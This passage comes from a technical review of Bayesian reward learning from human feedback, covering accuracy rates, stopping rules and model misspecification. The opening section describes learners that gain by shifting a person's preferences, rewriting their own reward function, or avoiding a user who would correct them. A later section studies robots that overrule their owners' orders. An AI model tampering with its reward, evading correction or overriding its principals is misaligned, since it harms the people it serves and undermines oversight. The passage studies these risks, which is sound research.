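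With λ = 0.8, the robot's estimate switches to "hurried" after four "fast" answers, so the robot gains by changing the owner if it plans at least 7 trips ahead. With full memory, the switch takes 21 answers, and the robot would have to plan at least 32 trips ahead. Discounting lets the robot gain sooner, but the incentive exists without it. The switching model from the previous section would also change its estimate after four answers, so tracking change in a more principled way doesn't remove the problem.

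Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting with two reward functions and an irreversible shift between them. If the long-run average reward after the shift can exceed the best average without it, a planner that scores each step by current preferences will cause the shift, provided it plans over a long enough period. Shortening that period isn't a reliable fix. Clickbait, for example, earns reward immediately and reduces users' trust later, so planning over a shorter period increases the incentive to use it.

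Forgetting can also let a robot rig its beliefs without changing the owner. As before, when λ = 0.8, ten uninformative questions lower its belief that the owner is careful from 95% to 58%. With the same trip values, the slow path is best before the questions, with an expected reward of 0.95 compared with 0.15 for the fast path. Afterwards the fast path is best, with an expected reward of 1.26, although the owner has revealed nothing new. A planner that evaluates its plans using its later belief therefore has a reason to ask the questions, while one that uses its current belief doesn't.

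The learner's motive to influence its feedback depends on how it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares several planning algorithms in a small grid world. The robot should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. It can visit a user who will correct the mistake, or it can alter the reward function directly.

| Planner | Motive regarding its reward function or feedback | What it does |
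|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive, even if its reward function changes | Make the reward easier to earn | Alters the function to reward both, and collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees later changes | Keep the current function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | None | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
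| Learns a fixed, unknown reward | Make the feedback more informative | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |

These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the robot's actions. Even the motive to get better information can lead the robot to cause harm, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

Only the first planner has an incentive to rewrite its objective. Discounting gives the second planner an incentive to keep its objective as it is. Each new answer reduces the weight of the old ones, so the robot can protect its current estimate by not asking for feedback.

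The third planner has no incentive to change its reward function, but it doesn't protect the person. Carroll and colleagues show that a system which replans at every step using Bob's current preferences never introduces him to conspiracy theories, but shows him more if something else converts him. It would also turn Derek into a poet, because he currently wants to become one.

As a safeguard, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences from how they would have developed under a baseline policy, regardless of motive. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be a human tutor. To enforce the limit, designers would have to estimate how the same person's preferences would have developed under the baseline, which they can't observe directly.

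## How does accuracy grow with the number of feedback events?

More feedback makes the learner more accurate on average if its model of the person is correct, the goal is fixed, and the learner doesn't distort the answers. The chance of picking the wrong reward from a short list of candidates falls exponentially with the number of feedback events. The error in continuous reward weights shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

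### Choosing from a short list

In the earlier example, a robot asks whether its owner prefers a slow path or a fast one, with equal priors and β = 1. If the owner is careful, each answer raises the log odds by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46 on average, so the expected log odds after n answers are 0.46n. Their standard deviation grows only with √n. After 25 answers the log odds average 11.6 with a standard deviation of 4.4, and after 100 they average 46 with a standard deviation of 8.9.

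For any true reward θ* and rival θ, the average gain per event is

Σ P(c | θ*) log [P(c | θ*) / P(c | θ)],

where the sum runs over the possible feedback c. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and it is positive whenever they differ at all.

| Answers | Chance that the robot's best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 11 | 95% |
| 21 | 99% |

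The table skips even numbers because the second answer doesn't improve the guess. It either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and the robot is still right 73% of the time.

To find the long-run rate, add up the probabilities of all the answer sequences that would mislead the robot. With equal priors, its chance of error is half the sum, over all sequences, of the smaller of the two hypotheses' probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

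error ≤ ½ ρⁿ, where ρ = Σ √(P(c | careful) × P(c | hurried)) = 2√(0.731 × 0.269) = 0.887.

Since 0.887 ≈ exp(−0.12), the bound shrinks as exp(−0.12n), where n is the number of answers. The bound is loose at first, at 27% after five answers when the true error is 12%, but the true error approaches the same exponential rate. In the long run, every six extra answers roughly halve the true error.

How quickly accuracy grows depends on how far apart the options are in value. If the slow path were worth only half a unit more to a careful owner and half a unit less to a hurried one, the robot would need about four times as many answers. If the gap were three units, it would need about a seventh as many.

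With a longer list of candidate rewards, the rival whose predicted feedback is most similar to the true reward's limits how fast accuracy grows. If the added rivals are equally distinct, the same kind of bound shows that a list a thousand times as long requires at most about 58 more answers at this noise level. Even if the person never makes a mistake, singling out one of 1,000 equally likely rewards takes at least ten questions, because a choice between two options provides at most one bit.

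### How long a bad prior lasts

The prior doesn't affect how fast the log odds grow. With a 10% prior on "careful", the robot needs about five answers on average to reach even odds. Any prior that gives the truth some probability will eventually lose its influence, but this can take a long time if the prior favours a rival hypothesis that the feedback hardly distinguishes from the truth.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with facial expressions. People watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their payment depended on its earnings. A neural network turned their reactions into evidence about which event had which reward, and the learner used this evidence to update its belief over the possible rankings of the three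 events. The researchers repeated the inference 100 times from each of six priors, using recordings the network had not been trained on.

Four of the six priors led to the true ranking. The hardest to overcome put 90% on the second-best ranking, which correctly put passengers first but swapped the penalties for roadblocks and parked cars. The other five rankings shared the remaining 10%, so the true ranking started at 2%, and the log odds favoring the second-best ranking over it were 3.8. Single gestures did little to distinguish a roadblock from a parked car. A 90% prior on the reverse of the true ranking would start with the same log odds, but the reactions should overcome it sooner, because people respond differently to gains and losses.

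All six priors would have worked with unlimited data and an exact likelihood, but here the recordings were limited and the likelihood came from an imperfect network. Cui and colleagues recommend a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to use another.

### When the weights are continuous

When a robot has to estimate a weight instead of just choosing between two hypotheses, some of the wrong values it must rule out are arbitrarily close to the true one. The information in one comparison determines how quickly the robot can rule them out.

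Suppose the robot is learning a single weight θ, and the two paths on show differ by x in the corresponding feature. Let p be the probability that the person picks the first path, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Under the noisily rational model, the slope of the log likelihood with respect to θ is β(y − p)x. At the true θ this slope averages zero, and its variance is

I = β² x² p(1 − p).

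Statisticians call I the Fisher information. It measures how sharply one answer distinguishes θ from nearby values. Independent comparisons add their information, so n of them provide nI. For large n the posterior is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of

1/√(nI) = 1 / (β |x| √(n p(1 − p))).

If β = 1, x = 1 and the person is nearly indifferent between the paths, p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and the standard deviation is 2/√n. It is 0.4 after 25 comparisons, 0.2 after 100 and 0.1 after 400. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many comparisons.

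The formula also shows that a more reliable person isn't always more informative. If one path is worth one unit more than the other, a comparison gives 0.20 units of information about θ at β = 1, a maximum of 0.44 at β of about 2.4, and only 0.005 at β = 10. At β = 10 the person gives the same answer almost every time, which reveals the sign of the weight but not its size. Reliable people are most informative when the two paths are close in value.

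The best questions have options that differ a lot in their features but hardly at all in total reward. For example, one path could pass much further from the wet patch but squeeze the groceries harder, by just enough to cancel out the benefit. Nearly identical paths don't help, because x is then near zero.

Learning more weights takes more comparisons because each comparison measures only one combination of the weights. Suppose the learner spreads n near-tied comparisons evenly over d directions, with feature differences of the same overall size. Each direction gets n/d comparisons, so the squared error in each weight is d times as large as with a single weight, and the total over d weights is d² times as large. The straight-line distance between the estimated and true weights is therefore proportional to d/√n. Going from two weights to six takes nine times as many comparisons for the same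 accuracy.

### Chosen questions against random ones

A learner that chooses its questions can avoid those whose answers it can already predict and those about features it already understands, which reduces the error at each n. But no comparison can give more than β²x²/4 units of information, so the error still falls as 1/√n as long as people answer noisily and the options can differ only by a limited amount.

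How much it helps to let a robot choose its queries varies between experiments. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) compared robots that asked for demonstrations in the states where they might lose the most reward with robots that received them in random states. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the robots that asked needed demonstrations from about 13% fewer states to reach the same standard.

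The choice of question seems to matter more when the robot starts with misleading information. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot arm that first received ten demonstrations of how to carry a cup or a utensil. The simulated teacher ignored one or two relevant features, such as the distance to a person. A standard learner used the demonstrations as its prior and then chose the most informative comparisons. It wasted early questions correcting false beliefs about the neglected features.

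Merker and colleagues' robot first estimated which features the teacher had neglected. It then corrected its prior by keeping what it had learned about well-taught features, discarding its beliefs about neglected ones, and moving the weights of apparently irrelevant features towards zero. Each robot's score was based on the true reward of the paths it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 set-ups, this robot scored 13.0% higher than the standard learner after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the set-ups.

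They also tested the idea with 12 people, who each answered ten comparisons per task. The corrected prior improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. Doing both improved it by more than the two separate improvements added together. The researchers supplied the true list of neglected features, so the study shows the value of identifying those features correctly, but not how often a robot would do so.

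Learning from chosen questions can also converge quickly from scratch. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), the CRED method reached the true reward within 15 questions for simulated users with ten different sets of weights. It was faster than the methods it was compared with, which were also purpose-built rather than purely random. In a follow-up, *CRED* (2026), real people answered only six questions per task. They reported a lower mental workload than with either alternative and found the questions easier to judge. That could improve accuracy if people make fewer mistakes on questions they find easy.

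Information gain is now the standard way to choose questions, according to *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), but the best rule depends on the noise and the goal. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studied how to rank items, such as student essays, that each have their own unknown quality. At low and moderate noise, asking about the pair whose order was most uncertain gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise, choosing the pair expected to most separate the items' estimated qualities worked better.

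In their moderate-noise setting, replacing 30% of the answers with random choices had little effect on the ranking. When two items are nearly tied, this replacement roughly halves the information per answer, so the learner probably had more comparisons than it needed. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a review of 101 data sets that found about ten comparisons per item to be enough in practice.

When the goal is only to find the best path, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, recommend other rules, including one that selects questions about rewards whose best paths would cause the most regret if the robot mistook one reward for another. They also note that asking questions in batches saves computing time but requires more questions. The highest-scoring questions at any moment tend to be nearly identical, so one answer makes the rest redundant.

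### How fast demonstrations teach

A demonstration usually gives more information than a comparison, but the error falls at the same rate with either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that with n independent demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the error itself shrinks as 1/√n.

They call the rate fast because it also applies to how well the learned reward predicts behaviour. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's trajectories and the predicted ones, minus the divergence that would remain under the best reward in the model. Earlier bounds on this kind of loss shrank only as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations. Under the new result, it takes twice as many.

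In the simplest case, where the model is correct and actions have predictable effects, the large-sample averages are

squared weight error ≈ d/(βn) and behaviour error ≈ d/(2n),

with d the number of weights. With six weights and 100 demonstrations, the behaviour error is about 0.03 nats. The first formula weights errors in each direction by how strongly they affect the objective that the method optimises, so an error in a weight that barely influences behaviour hardly counts. A learner can therefore score well on this measure while knowing little about some of the weights.

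Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate for the squared weight error in this case. Errors can be larger than these formulas predict when actions have random effects. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known, bounded features and that different weights always lead to different behaviour. It applies to a method that produces a single best estimate. With a smooth prior and many demonstrations, though, a Bayesian posterior normally narrows at the same rate. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations a real robot needs before the formulas become accurate.

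### What consistency guarantees

A consistency theorem guarantees that the posterior will eventually concentrate on the right answer, but it doesn't bound how long that takes. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the theorem in *KD-BIRL* as the first such result for Bayesian inference from demonstrations. Their learner uses a library of demonstrations from other tasks whose rewards are known. It estimates the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward from how often experts with similar rewards did similar things, instead of using the noisily rational formula.

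The theorem concerns the set of rewards whose predicted behaviour is within some small distance ε of the behaviour under the true reward R*. As the number of new demonstrations and the size of the library both go to infinity,

P(‖p(· | R) − p(· | R*)‖ < ε | all the data) → 1,

however small ε is. The prior must give some probability to rewards that predict almost the same behaviour as R*, and the candidate rewards must lie in a closed and bounded region. The library must also cover the range of possible rewards well enough for the estimated likelihood to approach the true one.

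The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find R* itself, because the posterior can stay spread over all the rewards that produce the same behaviour, in proportions that depend on the prior.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that, as comparisons accumulate, the posterior settles on a single set of weights if the comparisons are independent and vary in every feature direction, and the prior excludes no region of the possible weights. These weights are the true ones if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and otherwise the ones whose predictions come closest to the person's choices.

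A learner that chooses its own questions violates the independence condition, because each question depends on earlier answers. It could also stop asking about an item too early. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior still concentrates at the 1/√n rate if the learner keeps choosing some pairs at random, so that it keeps returning to every item.

### Where accuracy stops improving

If the feedback carries no information about some combination of weights, the error in that combination never falls. Suppose the robot only compares paths that squeeze the groceries equally, and its prior has a standard deviation of 1 for each of two weights, clearance and squeeze. After 100 near-tied comparisons, its error for clearance falls to about 0.2, while its error for squeeze stays at 1. The combined error is 1.02, and a million comparisons would only bring it down to 1.

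Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when a learner infers rewards from demonstrations, the directions it can't identify are the same whatever the true reward weights are. The features and the environment determine these directions, so a designer could look for them before collecting any feedback.

Merker and colleagues saw a plateau of this kind in simulation. In some runs, the robot told the simulated person to consider only the neglected features, so the answers depended on those features alone. When the robot combined this instruction with the standard prior, learning plateaued below the level it reached without the instruction. The robot learned about the neglected features from the answers but could not use them to directly correct its mistaken beliefs about irrelevant features.

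When the learner's score stops improving, it may have learned the reward, or its questions may no longer provide new information. If the learner's model of the person is wrong, the score can even fall with more feedback.

### When has the learner seen enough?

The grocery robot could decide in advance to ask 11 questions, which would bring its error down to about 5%. It can ask fewer questions on average by stopping as soon as it is 95% sure, which happens when one answer leads the other by three. With β = 1, this takes six answers on average because the robot stops early when the answers agree and continues when they don't. It is still wrong only about 5% of the time. Stopping this way doesn't bias the posterior, for the same reason that choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't.

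With many possible rewards, waiting until one of them has a 95% probability can be wasteful, since the leading candidates may all recommend the same behaviour. Trinh and colleagues base their rule on regret instead:

1. The robot draws sample rewards from its posterior.
2. For each sample, it calculates how much reward its current policy would lose if that sample were the truth. It divides this by the loss from acting at random, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random.
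3. It sorts the losses and takes one slightly above the 95th percentile, to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, this is roughly the 961st.
4. If that loss is below a limit set by the user, such as 0.3, the robot announces that it has seen enough.

The percentile bound comes from *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017). Earlier guarantees covered the worst possible reward, even if the demonstrations made it very unlikely. That reward puts all its weight on the feature where the robot's behaviour differs most from the person's. Brown and Niekum count only rewards that are plausible given the demonstrations.

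In a 5 × 5 grid with four features, the Bayesian bounds on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each of which showed the best action in one state. Two older methods needed about 65,000 and 146,000 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 0.5, and 1.6 million and 3.7 million to guarantee a loss below 0.1. Unlike the older guarantees, the Bayesian bounds depend on a prior and on a noisily rational person, so they are only as trustworthy as those assumptions.

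Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. A robot that stopped when its policy hadn't changed for several demonstrations often stopped too early, because consecutive demonstrations can repeat the same information. A robot that tested itself on held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as theirs but needed more data, partly because it couldn't learn from the demonstrations it had set aside.

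They then tried the three rules with 11 people:

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid task | States demonstrated, driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on regret | 22% | 25% |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 69% |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 60% |

Participants rated the resulting behaviour highest under the regret rule, but the differences in ratings weren't statistically significant. With human teachers, the rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation at the same limit. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative examples, whereas the simulated teachers chose states at random. If so, the teachers' choices reduced the number of demonstrations by much more than the 13% achieved by letting the robot choose.

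About 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. In a separate simulation, the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Other stopping signals can be misleading when the learner picks its own questions. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning that adaptive questioning inflates the standard reliability score for rankings. Their alternative score compares the spread of the items' estimated qualities with the posterior uncertainty about them. In simulations, it rose with the ranking's true accuracy.

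### Low regret with the wrong weights

The amount of feedback needed also depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose that, instead of choosing between "careful" and "hurried", the robot estimates the owner's preference for the slow path as a continuous weight, whose true value is 1. It takes the slow path whenever its estimate is above zero. The last column uses the large-sample formula, so it is only approximate for smaller numbers of feedback events.

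| Answers | Chance of taking the wrong path | Typical error in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 21 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 45 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

Increasing the number of answers from 11 to 45 makes the robot about a hundred times less likely to choose the wrong path but only halves the error in the estimated weight. Regret falls quickly because the robot's choice of path depends only on the weight's sign.

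The same gap appears in experiments. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, CRED's reward error was 84% lower than the best rival method's in a grid world and 97% lower on street maps. But its policies were only 5 percentage points more accurate in the grid world and 1 point more accurate on the street maps, because the rival's less accurate rewards already led to nearly the right behaviour.

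In a 5 × 5 grid, Mandyam and colleagues' learner got the reward wrong in some states but still directed the agent to the correct corner. Cui and colleagues tried their method live with ten people, and in seven sessions the learner ended with most probability on rewards that led to the best behaviour. It assigned high combined probability to the top two rankings in only three sessions. Those rankings differ only in whether a roadblock or a parked car is worse. The difference doesn't matter if a taxi can avoid both obstacles, but if it had to hit one, a learner with the two penalties swapped would choose the parked car, which is worse.

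## When does more feedback make the inference worse?

More feedback makes the inference worse when errors in the learner's model of the person let a false reward function predict the feedback better than the true one. Each new piece of feedback then tends to move the learner's belief further from the truth. A wrong model can also cause a milder problem that needs a different remedy, in which the learner favours the right reward function but is much too sure of it.

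### Where the belief ends up

In the previous section, the person's answers followed the predictions of one of the candidates. Suppose instead that the person gives feedback c with some other probability q(c), which no candidate predicts. Each event then shifts the log odds of candidate A over candidate B by an average of

Σ q(c) log [P(c | A) / P(c | B)] = KL(q ‖ P_B) − KL(q ‖ P_A).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, KL(q ‖ P_A), here measures how far A's predictions are from the person's real behaviour. If A has the smaller divergence, the log odds in its favour keep growing, and the learner becomes certain of A whether or not A is true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short heuristic argument for this result and credits the general proof to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. The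 review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally can't correct a wrong likelihood.

The formula favors hypotheses that predict the feedback well, and regret doesn't appear in it. A hypothesis loses a lot of probability when the owner gives an answer that it treated as almost impossible. Suppose the owner of the grocery-carrying robot hates squashed groceries, so a path that squashes them is worth 10 less than one that doesn't. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the owner cares this much or doesn't care at all, and assumes β = 1. Each time the owner picks the path that spares the groceries, the log odds for "cares" rise by 0.7. If the owner taps the wrong button by accident, the log odds fall by 9.3, because an owner who cares should almost never give that answer.

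If the owner slips on more than 7% of questions, the average shift is negative, so the robot will eventually conclude that the owner doesn't care, even if the owner chooses correctly nine times out of ten. A likelihood that allows for a 10% chance of a slip on any question would solve the problem, since a wrong answer would then subtract only 1.6. Jewson describes the weakness more generally: the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few outliers can decide the result. The traditional Bayesian remedy, like the slip rate, is to use a model that gives surprising data more probability.

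### Too confident, or wrong?

An error in β often affects only the learner's confidence. Suppose a robot is inferring whether its owner is careful or hurried, with equal priors, and assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1. Three "slow" answers in a row should make it 95% sure that the owner is careful. But the robot becomes 99.99% sure, because each answer adds 3 to the log odds instead of 1. Its posterior implies an error rate of about 1 in 8,000 in such cases, while the actual rate is about 1 in 21.

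The robot still favours the same hypothesis, because tripling the log odds doesn't change their sign. Its best guess is right as often as before, and further answers improve it at the same rate. The inflated confidence does harm when the robot uses it to make a decision. If the robot stops asking questions once it is 95% sure, it will stop after one answer and be wrong 27% of the time, whereas with the right β it would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

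With unequal priors, the wrong β can also change the conclusion. If the robot initially gives "careful" a 10% chance, one "slow" answer should raise that to 23%. With β = 3, it rises to 69%, so a single noisy answer leads the robot to conclude that "careful" is more likely than not.

Jewson explains that when the weights are continuous, the posterior under a wrong model usually still narrows to a bell curve centred on the weights that best predict the data. But the curve's width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary if we collected the data again, so a robot's 95% interval might contain even these best-predicting weights much less than 95% of the time.

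### A feature the robot can't see

Now suppose the owner is in a hurry and values the fast path 1 unit more than the slow one. They also dislike noise. On the hard kitchen floor, the fast path makes a clatter that lowers its value to them by 2 units, so there they prefer the slow path by 1 unit. The robot has no feature for noise.

With β = 1, the owner picks the slow path in the kitchen 73% of the time, the same rate the robot expects from a careful owner. The robot's mistake does no harm in the kitchen, but on carpet both paths are quiet and the owner wants the fast one. Before any feedback, the robot chooses at random on carpet and is wrong half the time. It is wrong there 73% of the time after one answer in the kitchen, 88% after five, and 99% after 21, the same percentages as its accuracy in the previous section.

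Mixing the settings doesn't necessarily help. If half the questions concern the kitchen and half the carpet, the owner picks each path equally often overall. Both hypotheses then predict the answers equally well, and the log odds wander without settling. After 100 answers, there is a 76% chance that the robot is at least 98% sure of one hypothesis, and either hypothesis is equally likely to be the one it favors. Berk shows by example that the posterior need not converge when several candidates are tied in this way.

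The robot ends up certain that the owner is careful if it asks more than half its questions in the kitchen, and certain that the owner is hurried if it asks fewer than half there. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners like this robot, whose own actions determine what data they see. For such a learner, the wrong model closest to the truth depends on the mix of actions it takes, and its behaviour may never stabilise.

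### When a robot overrules its owner

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the practical harm a wrong model can do. In each round of its game, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The robot treats the order as evidence about θ, updates its estimate, and takes the action that is best under that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. The rounds are separate, so an action has no effect on later choices.

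Obedience is the probability that the robot follows its owner's order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with a robot that always obeys. Such a robot repeats all its owner's mistakes, so another robot can gain an advantage over it only by sometimes disobeying.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior mean never does worse on average than an obedient one. As its estimate approaches the truth, it increasingly follows orders only when they are the best available. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys.

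The simulations used ten actions, ten features, and a person with β = 0.5 (the paper uses the inverse, 2). Weights and features came from normal distributions. The robot used no prior and estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the person's orders most probable. Its advantage rose over time towards the maximum, while its obedience fell. With less reliable people, the advantage grew more slowly because each order was weaker evidence, but it eventually reached a higher level because there were more mistakes to avoid.

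A wrong β did not affect this robot's choices, because changing β only rescales the maximum likelihood estimate, and doubling every weight doesn't change which action is best. A wrong β can change the choices of a robot that acts on the posterior mean, because β determines how strongly the orders count relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the maximum likelihood estimate, although it is cruder. The robot's confidence in that estimate may still be inaccurate, but it doesn't use its confidence when it only picks the top action.

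Errors in the list of features matter more:

| The robot's features | Obedience | Advantage over always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Falls until the robot follows only the best orders | Positive, rising to the maximum |
| Irrelevant extras included | Higher than with the correct list | Positive, still rising to the maximum |
| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Can be negative |

Extra features slow the robot down a little, since it has to learn that their weights are zero. With missing features, it can do worse than a robot that doesn't learn at all. The features in these simulations were independent of one another, so the missing ones probably acted as noise instead of pulling the other weights in a particular direction the way the clatter did in the kitchen. The robot lost reward by overruling orders that reflected something it couldn't measure.

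Some orders make no sense under any weights. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is never strictly the best, whatever the weights. If the owner orders it because it is quiet, and quietness is not one of the features, the robot won't obey.

Milli and colleagues use such orders to detect missing features. They prove that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, will obey its first order whenever some θ makes that order the best choice. Their robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if it had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying permanently. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

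The test works because, with ten actions available, there are many orders that no candidate reward function would explain. With a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so an order to take any of the other eight would raise suspicion. When the choice is between a slow path and a fast one, either answer fits some candidate, so the robot in the kitchen would pass the test every time.

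### Learning less from pushes that make no sense

A robot can decide how much to learn from each event instead of choosing permanently between learning and obeying. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by treating β as unknown. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, with the length of θ fixed because scaling θ would otherwise have the same effect as scaling β. If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the belief concentrates on that θ and a high β. If none does, the behaviour looks random under every candidate, so the robot infers a low β and its belief about θ stays close to the prior.

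In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief stayed spread over all 19 candidate weight vectors at the lowest values of β.

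The method failed when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot confidently concluded from one of these that the person was protecting the laptop. The inferred β is low only when the known features can't explain the behaviour, and here protecting the laptop could explain it, just as "careful" explains it perfectly in the kitchen example. Other participants took paths that avoided their bodies but not the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

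The joint belief takes too long to compute while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections they use a faster approximation:

1. The robot works out how the push, a, changes the features of its planned path.
2. It finds the gentlest push, a*, that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. It estimates β from the wasted effort, as β = k / (2μ(‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push and μ is the cost of effort.
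4. It converts this estimate into a probability p that the push was about a feature it knows, and multiplies its usual update by p.

A push straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so β is high. A twist that straightens the cup might also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have done that, so β is low. The update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + α p [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)].

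In the earlier example of this rule, a push changed the robot's weights for clearance and squeeze from (2, −1) to (1.8, −1.6). With p = 0.1, the weights would change only to (1.98, −1.06). To learn how β relates to p, the researchers recorded 12 other people after telling them which feature to correct.

Another 12 people then compared this robot with one that always used the full update. In two of the four tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that people were correcting in only one task of each pair. The two methods performed equally well when the robot had the feature, but when it lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret, which the study measured as the difference in features between the ideal path and the actual one. Its weights also fluctuated less.

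Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with this robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That seems right, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned to keep the cup upright. The statistics may overstate the result's precision. The main test has 187 degrees of freedom, so it seems to treat nearly all of the 192 recorded runs as independent, although they came from 12 people.

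A low β can also mean that the robot has the right features but the wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. They also note that a more flexible set of rewards makes a missing feature harder to detect, because some wrong reward will usually fit a small amount of data.

### A separate β for each type of feedback

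People can be reliable in one kind of feedback and clumsy in another. Suppose the owner steers the robot twice with an awkward joystick, and both demonstrations happen to look hurried. Then they pick the slow path in one comparison. If, for simplicity, we treat each demonstration as a choice between the same two paths and set β = 1 for everything, the log odds are −2 + 1 = −1, and the robot gives "careful" only a 27% chance. If β is really 0.1 for the joystick and 3 for comparisons, the log odds should be −0.2 + 3 = 2.8, which makes "careful" 94% likely.

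Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their robot first collected five pieces of feedback on each of four rewards it already knew, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. In grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards, fitting β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy, and did about as well as knowing the true β.

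Setting β too high harmed the inference much more than setting it too low. If a careful owner's first answer is mistakenly "fast", the robot's belief in "careful" drops to 43% with β = 0.3, to 27% with β = 1, and to 5% with β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially with the assumed β whenever the person makes a mistake. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood for any β, so a low value only makes the robot less confident. They recommend erring on the low side.

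A fitted β can partly make up for biases that aren't random noise. It reduced regret when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but it didn't help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, a robot with the correct model of the bias often did much better. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the usual formula predicted their behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward, so the behaviour provided little evidence about which reward was true.

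The value of β also affects which type of feedback a robot should ask for. Demonstrations usually reveal more than comparisons, but Ghosal and colleagues found the reverse for very noisy people, even when both types of feedback had the same β. A near-random demonstrator mostly shows paths that reveal nothing about the reward, whereas the robot can choose an informative pair of paths for the person to compare.

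In their user study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which type of feedback to request. The study is small, and it relied on people pursuing rewards that the researchers had assigned. Outside the laboratory, a robot usually can't assign people rewards to pursue.

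The alternative is to infer β and the reward from the same data. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) did this in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, using simulated people who steered a mobile robot through zones with different rules. Joint inference recovered preferences more accurately than a method that fixed β at a badly wrong value. A robot that assumed the wrong preferences also misjudged people's skill. After 20 demonstrations, joint inference couldn't reliably distinguish β = 0.1 from β = 0.2, but its estimates improved with 40.

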